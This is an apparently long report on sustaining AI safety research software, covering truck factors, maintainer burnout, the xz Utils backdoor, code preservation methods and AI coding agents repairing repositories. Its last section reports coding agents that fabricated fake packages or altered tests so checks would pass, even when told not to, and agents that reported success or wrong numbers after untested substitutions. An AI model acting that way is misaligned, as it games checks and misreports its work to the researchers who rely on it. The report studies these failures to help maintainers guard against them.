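No published study seems to have calculated truck factors for AI safety software. Owotogbe and colleagues came closest by counting the contributors to each robustness tool on 21 January 2026. A project can't lose more people than it has, so its contributor count is an upper limit on its truck factor. For the smallest tools, that limit is enough to determine the truck factor.

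| Tool | Contributors | Commits | Truck factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEC | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Paddle-Adversarial-Toolbox | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| AI Robustness Platform | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| RobustVLM | 2 | 24 | 1 or 2 |
| CleverHans | 108 | 3,203 | Unknown |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 109 | 13,057 | Unknown |

DEEPSEC's five commits may mean that a team wrote the code elsewhere and uploaded the finished version from one account. If so, more than one person understood the code, and its true truck factor is higher than 1.

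Contributor counts are almost useless for judging how much CleverHans and ART depend on one person. In the 2016 study, Backbone, a popular JavaScript library, had 248 developers, but only six counted as authors of any file, and its truck factor was 2. The five robustness tools that were still active show similar signs of concentration. Over the two years before the count, they had a median of 144 commits, and their most active developers had a median of 67. The two medians may come from different tools, but they suggest that one person often writes close to half of the changes.

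TransformerLens has many contributors too. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats*, in a copy from July 2025, counts 102 pull requests from 36 people over the previous year, 73 of them merged by the maintainers. But Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, from that February, lists six pull requests in a row from two accounts. Four came from an account that appears to be Bryce Meyer's, and two from one that appears to belong to his mentee, Fabian. Six pull requests are far too few to estimate the truck factor, and they date from a period when Meyer was doing most of the maintenance anyway.

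Anyone could calculate the truck factor of TransformerLens by running the public 2016 program on a copy of the repository. But the program would probably still count people who wrote much of the older code as authors, even if they no longer work on the library. It would also give full weight to files that belong to `HookedTransformer`, which the developers plan to remove. A better estimate would cover only the code the developers intend to keep, and only the last year or two of commits.

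For company projects, the program can make the opposite error and overstate the risk. The program's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, gives Google's TensorFlow a truck factor of 2 in November 2016, but Google would surely have hired replacements if two engineers had left. A developer of IPython, an interactive tool for Python, made the same point to Avelino and colleagues about the four people the program had named, saying that the project would simply "hire some more people".

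### What the commits do not show

A project needs people who can publish releases, keep any servers running, and find money, as well as people who understand its files. It is in trouble as soon as nobody can do one of these jobs, so its real truck factor is the smallest number of people able to do any one of them. If Ben's extra change raises the invented library's file-based truck factor to 2, but only Ana can publish new versions, its real truck factor is still 1.

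The right to publish a package is separate from the right to change its code. The Python Package Index, from which most users install Python libraries, accepts new versions only from accounts or automated systems that a project's owners have approved. If the only approved person disappears, other developers can keep improving the code, but the usual installation command will still fetch the old version. Lucent's latest changes never reached a numbered release, though the public record does not show whether missing rights were the reason. A group without publishing rights can only release a fork under a new name.

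Server access matters most for Neuronpedia. Another group could build a copy from the published code and data, but without control of the servers and the web address, it could not restart the original site or keep the links in published papers working. A commit history does not show who has this access.

The truck factor also doesn't measure contacts with funders. Neel Nanda, for example, already knew TransformerLens and SAELens well when he funded work on them. A successor with the same technical skills but no such contacts might need months to raise the same money.

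Commits give some indication of who understands a project's design, but an unreliable one. Ferreira and colleagues describe a developer of Symfony, a PHP framework, whose colleagues named him as one of the 15 people the project depended on, although he ranked 22nd by number of commits. He was known for drawing other people into discussions of proposed changes. An experienced engineer who mostly reviews other people's code can be just as important, and the engineers surveyed by Jabrayilzade and colleagues ranked code review second only to commits as a way of gaining and sharing knowledge. A count of Jonah Larson's commits to version 3 of TransformerLens would not show how much he relied on Meyer's answers to his questions.

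Code written by AI may make commits an even worse guide to who knows the code. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) looked at files in which developers had linked to the ChatGPT conversations they used, and measured how much of the suggested code the developers had copied unchanged. They then simulated the same rate of copying in 24 popular projects, removing credit for the copied lines in 10% to 50% of each developer's files. To estimate expertise, they used a newer formula that counts the lines each developer added. Most of the simulated scenarios measurably changed the estimates of who knew the code.

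The simulation assumes, without testing it, that developers learn less from code they copy than from code they write. If this is true, a maintainer who has an AI system draft most of a new adapter will look like its expert in the commit history without being one. The file's truck factor could then be zero from the day it is merged.

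## The workload and burnout of single maintainers

A truck factor of 1 shows how much a project would lose if its maintainer left, but not how likely the maintainer is to leave. That depends partly on their workload, much of which doesn't appear in the commit history.

### A maintainer's week

The single maintainer of an interpretability library answers users' questions and triages new issues, separating real bugs from duplicates and misunderstandings. The maintainer also reviews pull requests, prepares releases and fixes whatever the latest version of PyTorch or Transformers has broken. A maintainer without a salary for this work also has to raise money, as Johnny Lin did for Neuronpedia while working 70 or more hours a week.

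Some of the best figures on how maintainers divide their time come from Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers and sells businesses assurances about the software. More than 400 maintainers answered its survey in mid-2024. According to Grams's *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security*, they spent 50% of their time on day-to-day maintenance, 35% on new features and 11% on security. Tidelift counted questions, triage, review, documentation and dependency updates together as day-to-day maintenance, so there are no separate figures for them.

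According to DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software*, 78% of unpaid maintainers work ten hours a week or less, while 82% of professional ones work more than 20. The table applies Tidelift's shares to a ten-hour week for unpaid maintainers and a 20-hour week for paid ones.

| Work | Unpaid: share | Unpaid: hours | Paid: share | Paid: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
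| Day-to-day maintenance | 48% | 4.8 | 53% | 10.6 |
| New features | 39% | 3.9 | 29% | 5.8 |
| Security | 10% | 1.0 | 13% | 2.6 |
| Fundraising and everything else | 3% | 0.3 | 5% | 1.0 |

The respondents maintain software of all kinds, and maintenance probably takes up a larger share of the work on AI safety tools because new models and library versions arrive so often. The small figure for fundraising is an average, and some maintainers, such as Lin and Bryce Meyer, had to write appeals to keep working at all.

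### Why requests outgrow reviewers

Nadia Eghbal, who studied open-source communities while working at GitHub, explained in her book *Working in Public* (2020) why popularity can hurt a maintainer. New users can copy code without taking anything away from other users, but every question or bug report uses some of the maintainer's limited attention. Eghbal compared many popular projects to stadiums, where a few people perform for a large crowd. New contributors do not necessarily help, because many send one small change, which a maintainer has to review, and never return.

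*BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026), a study of burnout among open-source developers, points out that users can make unlimited requests for free, and that developers have no manager who can reassign some of their work.

A maintainer can fall behind quickly as a library gains users. As a rough example, suppose a library has 1,000 users, each makes one request every two years, and a request takes half an hour. The requests take 250 hours a year, or 4.8 hours a week, which is all the maintenance time in the unpaid week described above. If the library grows to 2,000 users, it receives 1,000 requests a year and the maintainer can handle only 500, so the backlog grows by 500 a year until a second person gives the library as much time as the first.

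Support requests probably grow more slowly than the number of users, since one bug report can serve everyone who has the same problem. Users are also the people most likely to take over a project, but a backlog of unresolved issues can deter them. Three of the new core developers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed named a large backlog as a barrier.

### Why maintainers stop

Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, asked developers why their projects had failed. Among the 5,000 most-starred projects on GitHub in September 2016, they found 618 that had received no commits for a year or whose README declared them unmaintained. They wrote to 414 developers, received 118 replies, and took another 36 explanations from READMEs. After they excluded finished projects and those whose developers planned to revive them, among others, 104 failed projects remained.

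The most common reason for abandonment was a stronger competitor (27 projects). Twenty projects had become obsolete, and 14 relied on outdated technology, as Lucid did. The main contributor had run out of time in 18 cases and lost interest in another 18. Some projects had more than one reason. Only one developer blamed users' demands, describing them as mostly trivial issues. Of the 118 who replied by e-mail, 82 had received no funding.

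Burnout appears far more often in Tidelift's survey of several hundred maintainers, which Grams dates to late 2022 in *Maintainer burnout is real*. According to a copy of that post on Sonar's site, 22% had quit maintaining a project and 36% had considered it. Of those who had quit or considered quitting, 54% said other things in their life or work had taken priority, 51% had lost interest, 44% cited burnout, and 38% were not earning enough to make the work worthwhile. Burnout was therefore a reason for about a quarter of all respondents (44% of 58%).

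The two surveys' results differ partly because the researchers asked in different ways. Coelho and Valente let developers explain in their own words why they had stopped, while Tidelift listed burnout as a possible reason, and most of the people who gave reasons had only thought about quitting. Some who told Coelho and Valente that they had lost interest may have been burnt out, since psychologists treat disengagement as part of burnout. Sanko and colleagues add that people in the worst state are the least likely to answer a survey. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need pay, as is clear from its advertisement for a report on the benefits of paying them (Tidelift, 2024). This is a reason not to rely on its figures alone, though it doesn't make them wrong.

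Miranda Heath, a psychologist, has studied how burnout develops. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* reports that the software company Sentry paid for her research, which drew on 57 texts from the open-source community and interviews with seven developers. Heath writes in *Burnout in Open Source* that many maintainers work a "double shift", with a full-time job during the day and several hours of unpaid maintenance afterwards. Some users insult them or treat the software as a service they have paid for. Maintainers often feel guilty about leaving requests unanswered, which makes it harder to refuse them.

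Heath's material explains how burnout happens but can't show how common it is, because many of the people she studied had chosen to write about it. She also cites a figure of 73% for developers who have been burnt out at some point, but it comes from a general survey of 26,348 software developers, most of whom presumably don't maintain an open-source project.

Developers who leave a project sometimes return. In a study of 18 projects by Calefato and others, summarised by Nourry and colleagues, every core developer took at least one break and 45% disengaged completely for at least a year. Their chance of returning was between 35% and 55%. A large team can cover for somebody who is away for a year, but when a project has a single maintainer, downstream users have no way to tell a long break from abandonment.

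### Detecting burnout from public records

Sanko and colleagues tried to detect burnout before a maintainer announces it. Their program calculates a monthly risk score from 14 signs in a person's GitHub activity, such as more work outside usual hours, fewer commits and more expressions of tiredness. It compares each person only with their own past activity.

The researchers tested the program on 68 contributors to ten projects. Ten had publicly said they were burnt out, 12 had sharply reduced their activity, and 46 had done neither. For six of the ten who announced burnout, the score stayed high for at least three months, giving a warning six to 15 months before the announcement. When the researchers also counted a single high peak as a warning, the program identified eight of the ten. It also flagged 11 of the 46 who had done neither, though some of them may have been burnt out without saying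 so.

These results are promising, but the sample is very small, and the researchers used the same ten cases to set the weights of the signs. When they held out each case in turn, seven of the ten still ranked high. False alarms would be a problem in practice. If one maintainer in ten is heading for burnout and the program performs as it did here, only about a quarter of its alerts will be right (it would flag 8% of all maintainers correctly and 22% wrongly). The researchers therefore recommend responding to an alert with a friendly question rather than a formal intervention.

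The program is also a poor fit for academic tools at present. The researchers required three years of history for each person, and Meyer was primary maintainer of TransformerLens for less than two. Because the program reads GitHub, it cannot count the hours a maintainer spends on grant applications or private messages from users.

### Academic careers

A doctoral student who spends ten hours a week on a library for four years gives it about one year of full-time work. People who write software in other fields say that careers there, as in computer science, depend more on papers than on software. The *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025) says that institutions in European physics often judge software specialists mainly on their papers, even though the specialists spend most of their time on software. *The Critical Importance of Software for HEP* (2025) makes a similar complaint about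 particle physics, where data analysis and detector hardware bring more recognition. *The Cross-Survey Decade* (2026) says that building shared tools in astronomy is "currently not a wise career choice" and that even the most successful software projects there have fixed-term funding with no way to continue it. The people making these arguments have an interest in better careers for software specialists, and they don't measure how much software work hurts a career, but they agree across several fields.

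Short contracts add to the problem. *The State of Research Software Development at Paul Scherrer Institute* (Weinold, Gsell and Germann, 2025) reports on an autumn 2025 survey of staff at the Swiss research centre. Staff on temporary contracts, such as PhD students, do a large share of the software work, including on software that is often critical to the institute. Permanent staff had more experience. Most respondents spent a quarter or less of their time on software, and only about 13% spent all of it. The survey had just over 50 respondents, who were presumably more interested in software than their colleagues.

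The 2026 International RSE Survey of research software engineers may give a broader picture. *RSE Survey Data Release* (Donnay, 2026) reports more than 950 responses from 55 countries. The organisers released the data in June 2026 and plan to publish detailed analyses over the following year.

Users notice when a maintainer's contract or degree ends. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an AI engineer reports that their company relied on a deep learning annotation tool until its developer graduated, after which nobody maintained it. *Cycling on the Freeway* (Westner, 2024) describes widely used neuroscience analysis packages that depend on one to three people each. Many of these people could earn more elsewhere. According to *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025), participants in a 2024 meeting of American grant holders called for stable career paths to keep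 such specialists from leaving for industry. The pull of industry is probably stronger in AI safety, where good maintainers have the skills that AI companies want.

### The xz Utils backdoor

A maintainer's exhaustion can create a security risk even if they don't leave the project. Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, largely alone for many years. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The following year, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere and probably belonged to the same operation. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work and gained the right to publish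 releases.

In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of xz that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service without a password. Part of the malicious code was only in the release packages, so people who read the public repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then, the two versions had reached mostly test and fast-updating editions of Linux.

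Pressure and exhaustion evidently made Collin more willing to accept help, but a rested maintainer might also have trusted someone who had done good work for more than a year. The maintainers of TransformerLens were succeeded by people they knew, which offers some protection that a record of good pull requests does not. In *Burnout in open source*, a talk at FOSDEM 2026, Heath counted at least four major security incidents in which burnout played a part.

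### Do the remedies work?

Adding a co-maintainer increases the hours available, but Coelho and Valente found little success with this remedy in the 104 failed projects they studied. Volunteers offered to help with five of them, and the owners ignored or declined every offer. One owner first wanted a plan of what the volunteers hoped to achieve. Two other projects went to new maintainers, who made only minor changes.

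Every project in that sample had failed, though, so it could not include successful rescues. The researchers also looked at 348 other projects that had received five or fewer commits in a year. Over the next year, 182 failed and 35 recovered, so a maintainer who waits until activity has almost stopped has poor odds of reviving the project. Of the 35 that recovered, 14 had attracted new core developers and two had gone to new maintainers. Co-maintainers can revive a project, but the study doesn't show how many owners looked for one without success.

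Researchers do not know whether a co-maintainer also prevents burnout. Sanko and colleagues want to use their score to test the effects of extra maintainers and steady funding, which they say researchers cannot yet measure on a large scale.

Single maintainers can reduce their work by limiting requests instead of adding people. Heath reports that developers who avoid burnout ignore bug reports without a small example that reproduces the fault, spend no more effort reviewing code than its author spent writing it, and learn to say no. This advice is sensible, but it comes from people who avoided burnout, and others may have followed it and burnt out anyway. It matters more as contributors send AI-written code they don't understand.

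Written rules for contributors are one way to set such limits. Coelho and Valente found them in 72% of the most popular projects and only 16% of the failed ones. But only 13% of the least popular projects in their starting sample had them, so the rules may be a result of success. Nourry and colleagues also cite research by Qiu and others, who found that developers were less likely to contribute to projects with strict guidelines. HELM requires contributors to open an issue first, which suits volunteers who want to limit their workload but would be risky for a project looking for a successor.

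There is less evidence on whether closing old issues or holding office hours helps. Closing an issue shortens the list without fixing the fault, and a user who still has the problem may report it again. Office hours could let a maintainer answer several people at once, but Jonah Larson's offer of time in his calendar could equally attract questions that users would otherwise have answered themselves. Telling users to fork the code moves the work to them, and few forks become successors. Coelho and Valente found that the most popular fork had 13 stars or fewer for three quarters of the failed projects they studied.

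Maintainers seem to give dull work more attention when they are paid. Paid maintainers are 55% more likely to adopt important security and maintenance practices, according to Tidelift's figures in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, though this may partly be because companies choose to pay people who already work that way. Heath warns that money can make burnout worse if funders take control of the project, because people with less say over their work burn out more easily. She suggests spreading the funding across several sources, which would protect a maintainer's independence but mean more applications and reports to write.

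## Preserving code for reproduction or keeping it working

When a maintainer stops updating a tool, the harm depends on what people want from the code. Checking a published result requires the original code and the same versions of its dependencies, while applying the method to a new model requires code that works with current versions of them. Hasselbring and colleagues recommend archiving research software for reproduction and actively maintaining it for reuse.

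Code can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. A specialist can still rebuild Lucid's old environment and check a published picture, but can't use Lucid to study a current language model. TransformerLens 3.0 supports many new models, but may give different internal values from those in an older paper. Corrections can also make old results harder to reproduce. Version 0.4.12 of lm-evaluation-harness repaired the damaged answer options in GPQA, so a researcher who installs it may not get the score that an earlier paper reported.

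### Five ways to preserve code

| Method | What it fixes | What can still break it |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged commit | The project's own code | Changes in any dependency |
| Exact dependency versions | The packages that the code installs | A new version of Python, or the removal of an old package |
| Container | Nearly all the software on the machine | Deletion of the stored image, or a new graphics processor |
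| Guix or Nix | The recipe for every package, including its dependencies | Missing source code, proprietary software, some hardware differences |
| Deposit with Zenodo or Software Heritage | The survival of the deposited files | Anything that the author left out |

Each of the first four methods pins down more of the software environment than the one before it. A deposit protects against the loss of files, so it works best combined with one of the other methods.

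A Git tag is a readable name for a commit, such as "v1.0". The owner of a repository can move a tag to different code (Courtès, Sample and colleagues, 2024, *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*). Git computes a commit's long identifier from its contents, so a paper that gives the identifier always refers to the same code.

Pinning dependencies means listing the exact version of every package the code needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer must still be able to find those versions years later. The Python Package Index keeps old packages indefinitely, but according to Courtès and colleagues it has not committed to any retention policy. An old package may also have no build for a newer version of Python, as happened with TensorFlow 1 in Colab.

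### How containers age

A container image is a snapshot of a file system containing a program and the software it needs. Docker, the usual tool for making one, follows a recipe called a Dockerfile. A stored image doesn't change, but rebuilding it from the Dockerfile may produce a different result each time unless the file pins every package.

*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reran the recipes for 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. Only 43 of the failures were due to a missing base image, the ready-made image on which a recipe builds. Of 121 recipes for Docker's official images, 106 (88%) still worked. If failures continued at the same rate, about 45% of the ordinary recipes would work after five years, though nobody has tested this.

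A successful build often contained different software. The researchers could compare the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the originals:

| What matched the original image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every package, in exactly the same version | 70 | 6% |
| Every package, in the same major and minor version | 271 | 25% |
| Every package, in the same major version | 406 | 37% |
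| The same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |

Storing the image avoids these changes, but 2,079 of the 3,620 images the projects had uploaded to an online registry were no longer available. Many of the missing images were probably routine test builds that nobody meant to keep, so an image that an author deposits deliberately should last longer.

Following standard advice on writing Dockerfiles, such as fixing package versions, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a Dockerfile still worked. Malka and colleagues still recommend fixing versions where possible, but warn that this is no guarantee. They studied only builds that happened entirely inside Docker, so Dockerfiles that depend on steps outside Docker may age worse.

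Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, used a much stricter test. He sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with recently changed Dockerfiles and could build images from 1,123 (56%). He then built each image twice on the same system. Only 30 pairs were bit-for-bit identical, and standardising the timestamps made another 209 identical. The other differences included log files and caches, which rarely matter to a researcher repeating an experiment. Such differences matter more for security, because identical copies let an outsider confirm that a published image came from the published code.

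### Guix and Nix

Guix and Nix are functional package managers, which treat each package as the output of a function of its source code, dependencies and build instructions. Changing any of these inputs produces a different package. According to *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), Nix puts a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the inputs) in each package's storage path, so many versions can exist side by side. Guix users can record the exact state of the package collection with one command and return to it with another, as *Reproducing software environments* (2021) explains.

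*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), by the team behind the 2026 Docker study, rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% built successfully. The share bit-identical to the originals was mostly between 69% and 91%, but it fell sharply in June 2020, when a change in pip, Python's package installer, left only 6% of the Python packages identical.

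This success rate isn't directly comparable with the 72% for Docker, because the Nix test took source code and dependencies from the project's store of past files, while the Docker recipes had to fetch theirs from wherever they were still available. The Nix store has never deleted old files, but its operators have discussed doing so.

To measure how much source code would be missing without such a store, Courtès and colleagues tried to download the source of every package in Guix's May 2019 release from its original address. After almost five years, 8.5% of the sources had disappeared or changed. One missing version of OpenJDK, which runs Java programs, would also have meant the loss of 184 packages that depend on it.

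Guix therefore falls back on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. In January 2024 the archive held 94% of the sources Guix was using at the time, and 85.5% of those it had used since 2019. Retrieving them automatically is harder, because a user who returns to the 2019 version of Guix also returns to its retrieval code, which could fetch little besides Git repositories.

The main gap for AI research is proprietary software. Courtès and colleagues cover only free and open-source packages, but most PyTorch users who run models on NVIDIA processors also need NVIDIA's proprietary CUDA libraries.

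### Depositing the files

The owner of a GitHub repository can delete it at any time, whereas Zenodo, an archive for research files, stores a fixed copy and gives it a permanent identifier for citation. Sutawika and colleagues deposited version 0.4.12 of lm-evaluation-harness there as a single 10.8 MB file. The file contains the harness but not PyTorch, the models or most of the test data. That release updated the addresses of two datasets, so archived copies of earlier versions still contain the old addresses.

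Software Heritage archives source code with its whole development history and collects much of it automatically. Researchers can also request that a repository be archived. *How to use Software Heritage for archiving and referencing your source code* (2019) describes three steps: preparing the repository, saving it and citing it in the paper. The archive is for source code, so model weights and container images need to be stored elsewhere.

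### Drivers, weights and closed models

A container uses the host machine's graphics driver. Newer drivers can usually run older CUDA programs, but new graphics processors are a bigger problem because an old copy of PyTorch may contain no code compiled for them. The Docker and Nix studies tested whether software could be built, not whether it ran on graphics processors, so they don't show how often these failures occur.

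Research code usually downloads its model weights and datasets. A script that loads a model by name gets whatever the publisher currently offers under that name, and fails if the publisher has deleted the model. Authors can record the exact revision and, if the licence allows, deposit a copy. Missing materials are a common obstacle to reproduction. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies and had to drop eight because they could not realistically obtain the data or hardware.

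Closed models are the hardest case, because only the company has the weights. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) warns that proprietary models can change without adequate notice and may give different answers to the same question. When a company withdraws a model, even well-preserved code that calls it returns an error. If the company instead puts a newer model behind the same name, the code still runs but gives different results, which is worse because a reader may not notice.

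Authors can save every prompt and reply, along with the model's name and the date. Readers can then check the scoring and the statistics, but they can't try a new prompt on the old model. This limit mainly affects papers on evaluations and attacks. Most interpretability research needs access to a model's internal activations, so it uses models whose weights researchers can download and keep.

### The Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge

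Some much older code has survived surprisingly well. In ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge*, the organisers invited researchers to rerun their own code from papers published before 2010, with as few changes as possible, and expected most attempts to fail.

The journal ReScience C lists 22 reports from the challenge and marks only two as failed reproductions, both involving Fortran programs. Konrad Hinsen wrote one of those two reports and also reported a success with a Python program.

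The 20 other reports don't imply a 91% success rate, because the participants were volunteers, and people who had lost their code had little reason to take part. The participants also knew their own programs, unlike an ordinary reader. Four of the reports are labelled replications rather than reproductions, so they may involve new code.

The results are also a poor guide to AI safety software because only one report lists Python as its language, while five list Fortran and several others list C, both of which have changed slowly. PyTorch did not exist when these papers came out. The challenge does show that code can still run more than ten years after its paper was published if it has few dependencies and its author is available to help.

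### Badges and checklists

Several computer science conferences run artifact evaluation, in which reviewers examine a paper's software, data and scripts. Papers that pass can receive a badge. Hasselbring and colleagues explain that reviewers may consider whether others can obtain the same results and whether the material is documented well enough to reuse.

Checklists rely more on the authors' own statements. The REFORMS checklist by Kapoor and colleagues has 32 items, five of them on rerunning the work. Authors provide:

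- the dataset, with a link or permanent identifier
- the exact version of the code
- a description of the computers they used
- a README with instructions
- a script that produces all the results in the paper

The checklist is for research that uses machine learning to support scientific claims, such as predictions about people's lives. Research on machine learning methods is outside its main scope, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could be useful there.

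These requirements apply when the authors submit or publish the paper. Reviewers don't check a year later that the code still installs, and authors don't promise to answer bug reports. Hasselbring and colleagues mention a genetics study whose authors uploaded all their code on a single day in 2014 and had not changed it five years later. This would satisfy a rule that authors must publish their code.

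Conferences would have no practical way to enforce a maintenance requirement after accepting a paper, and the work would often fall on students about to leave the university. A more realistic improvement would be to print the test date and software environment on the badge, so that readers don't mistake an old check for a current one.

### One paper, frozen on publication day

Suppose a paper uses activation patching in TransformerLens 2 to study how Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. The researchers also train an SAE on one layer and use a closed model to label the SAE's features. The hours below are rough estimates for someone who knows the code.

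| What to do on publication day | Hours |
|---|---|
| Run everything on a second machine and fix what fails | 6 |
| Record exact versions of all packages, Python and the graphics driver | 1 |
| Build a container and export the finished image to a file | 3 |
| Record the model's revision and save the SAE weights | 1 |
| Save the prompts, the closed model's labels and the final numbers | 2 |
| Write a small test that runs without a graphics processor | 2 |
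| Write instructions, including the expected results | 2 |
| Deposit the files and put the identifiers in the paper | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** |

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features for activations of 2,304 numbers has two large matrices, which together take up 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 × 4 bytes, or about 300 MB. The language model itself takes up about 5 GB.

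The expected results should include a tolerance, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different graphics processors may add in different orders, so a patching score of 0.52 might come out as 0.519 without anything being wrong.

Five years later, a reader can run the container and repeat the patching experiments. If the old version of PyTorch doesn't support the reader's GPU, a model of this size can still run slowly on a CPU. The reader can also check the feature labels against the saved text, but can't generate new ones if the company has withdrawn the closed model. With only a Dockerfile, the reader would first have to rebuild the container, and the build might fail.

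The container won't help with a model released after it was built, because its copies of TransformerLens and Transformers don't contain the code to support it. Keeping the repository up to date instead might take two hours a month, or 120 hours over five years, nearly seven times as long as freezing it. Even that might not be enough to add support for new architectures.

### Is it worth maintaining paper code?

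For most papers, the case against maintaining the code is strong. Hardly anyone outside the original study runs its scripts, and keeping them working would take time from new research. Someone who needs the method can often reimplement it from the paper, as Edward Raff's experiment showed. A careful archive lets readers check the original result without ongoing maintenance.

The main argument for keeping code working is that safety claims can go out of date even when the original result was correct. A paper may show that a detector catches deceptive answers, or that a defence stops a certain attack, in the models of its time. Its readers mostly want to know whether this is still true of current models, which an archived experiment can't show.

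This is a good reason to keep the method working, but not necessarily the paper's whole repository. Somebody can add the method to a library that already has a maintainer and leave the rest frozen. The archive then has a second use, as a check that the new version reproduces the old numbers on the old model before anyone tries it on a new one. Without that check, a researcher whose detector fails on a new model can't tell whether the claim no longer holds or the new code has a bug.

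Porting a method also takes time, and the original authors may no longer be available to explain the details. The argument for keeping code working is therefore strongest for evaluations and attacks that researchers want to repeat on every major model, since rewriting them each time would take more work than maintaining one version. It is much weaker for a study of a single circuit in a single model, where the archived container already gives readers most of what they need.

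## Using AI coding agents to repair and maintain repositories

Rebuilding an old environment or porting a method to current libraries can take a person days, but AI coding agents can now do much of this work in minutes or hours. An agent is a language model connected to a computer through software called a scaffold, which runs each command the model chooses and returns the output so the model can choose the next command. Agents are often good at getting research code to run, but much less reliable at checking that the repaired code does what it did before.

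### One broken repository, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical study of how Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests had been released with only its scripts, a README and a list of packages without version numbers. A researcher now asks an agent to get the experiments running.

The agent first rebuilds the environment by reading the README and scripts, installing the packages, and trying other versions when packages conflict. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether the code is for checking the published result or for studying newer models. If it is for newer models, the agent might install TransformerLens 3.

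When an agent can't obtain a package, it should stop and report the problem, but *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found that agents often invent a replacement. Matter built four small repositories that each needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests. SetupX, an agent system for installing repositories, did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt forbade it. In a simpler system, Matter combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, and neither of two models fabricated anything in 16 runs. The samples are small, and SetupX needed further changes before the remedy worked there, but a maintainer can try the same instructions with little effort.

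Once the packages are installed, the agent runs the script, which stops because version 3 of TransformerLens no longer has `cache_all`, a function for storing activations. The cause is clear from the error message in this case, but often it isn't. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a PyTorch program that crashed because the path to its folder was too long for the connections between its processes. Several agents worked this out and changed one setting so that the program loaded its data without helper processes.

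The agent then replaces `cache_all` with `run_with_cache` and, because the migration guide recommends TransformerBridge for new code, changes how the script loads the model. Small repairs are safer than rewrites. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents got the right answer in 95% of 269 runs in which they fixed the cause of a failure, but in only 68% of 59 runs in which they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain it. In one rewrite, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't install an R package, so it reimplemented the analysis with different preprocessing and reported a wrong number. Somebody who understands the method should check the agent's changes for this kind of substitution.

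Most paper repositories have no tests, so the agent writes its own, which may be too easy. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set up the code for AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. The agent tested the method on a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The AdaLoRA paper's actual experiment crashed because the agent had not installed a required package. Researchers can avoid this by choosing, before the agent starts, a command that must run successfully, such as one that runs the patching experiment on ten prompts.

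### A repair that runs but changes the numbers

In the example, the repaired script runs to the end but no longer measures what the paper measured. The agent left out the call to `enable_compatibility_mode`, so TransformerBridge did not centre the logits as the old loading function had. TransformerLens' migration guide describes this new default as the biggest change in behaviour.

Suppose a paper reports how much one attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens, adds to the logit of the token that begins a refusal. For simplicity, assume there are only three possible tokens. The head adds 2.6 to the logit of the refusal token and 1.1 and 0.8 to the other two. Centring subtracts the average, 1.5, which gives 1.1, −0.4 and −0.7. The paper reports the centred value, 1.10, but the repaired script prints the uncentred value, 2.60.

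A test with reference outputs catches this. While the original environment still works, somebody runs the code on a few fixed inputs and saves the results. Every later version of the code then has to satisfy

|new result − reference| ≤ tolerance

If the model's final logits for the three tokens are 5, 3 and 1, the test might look like this:

| Output | Reference | Tolerance | After the agent's repair | With compatibility mode |
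|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusal token | 0.867 | 0.005 | 0.867, passes | 0.867, passes |
| Refusal logit minus the next highest | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.00, passes | 2.00, passes |
| Head's contribution to the refusal logit | 1.10 | 0.01 | 2.60, fails | 1.10, passes |

A test that checks only the model's predictions can pass even when the internal quantities the paper is about are wrong, so the reference values must include those quantities. To choose a tolerance, the authors can run the original code several times, preferably on different machines, and set the tolerance slightly above the largest difference between runs. If the original code no longer runs, the repaired code can be compared only with the paper's printed results, where a value of 1.1 could have been rounded from 1.06 or 1.14.

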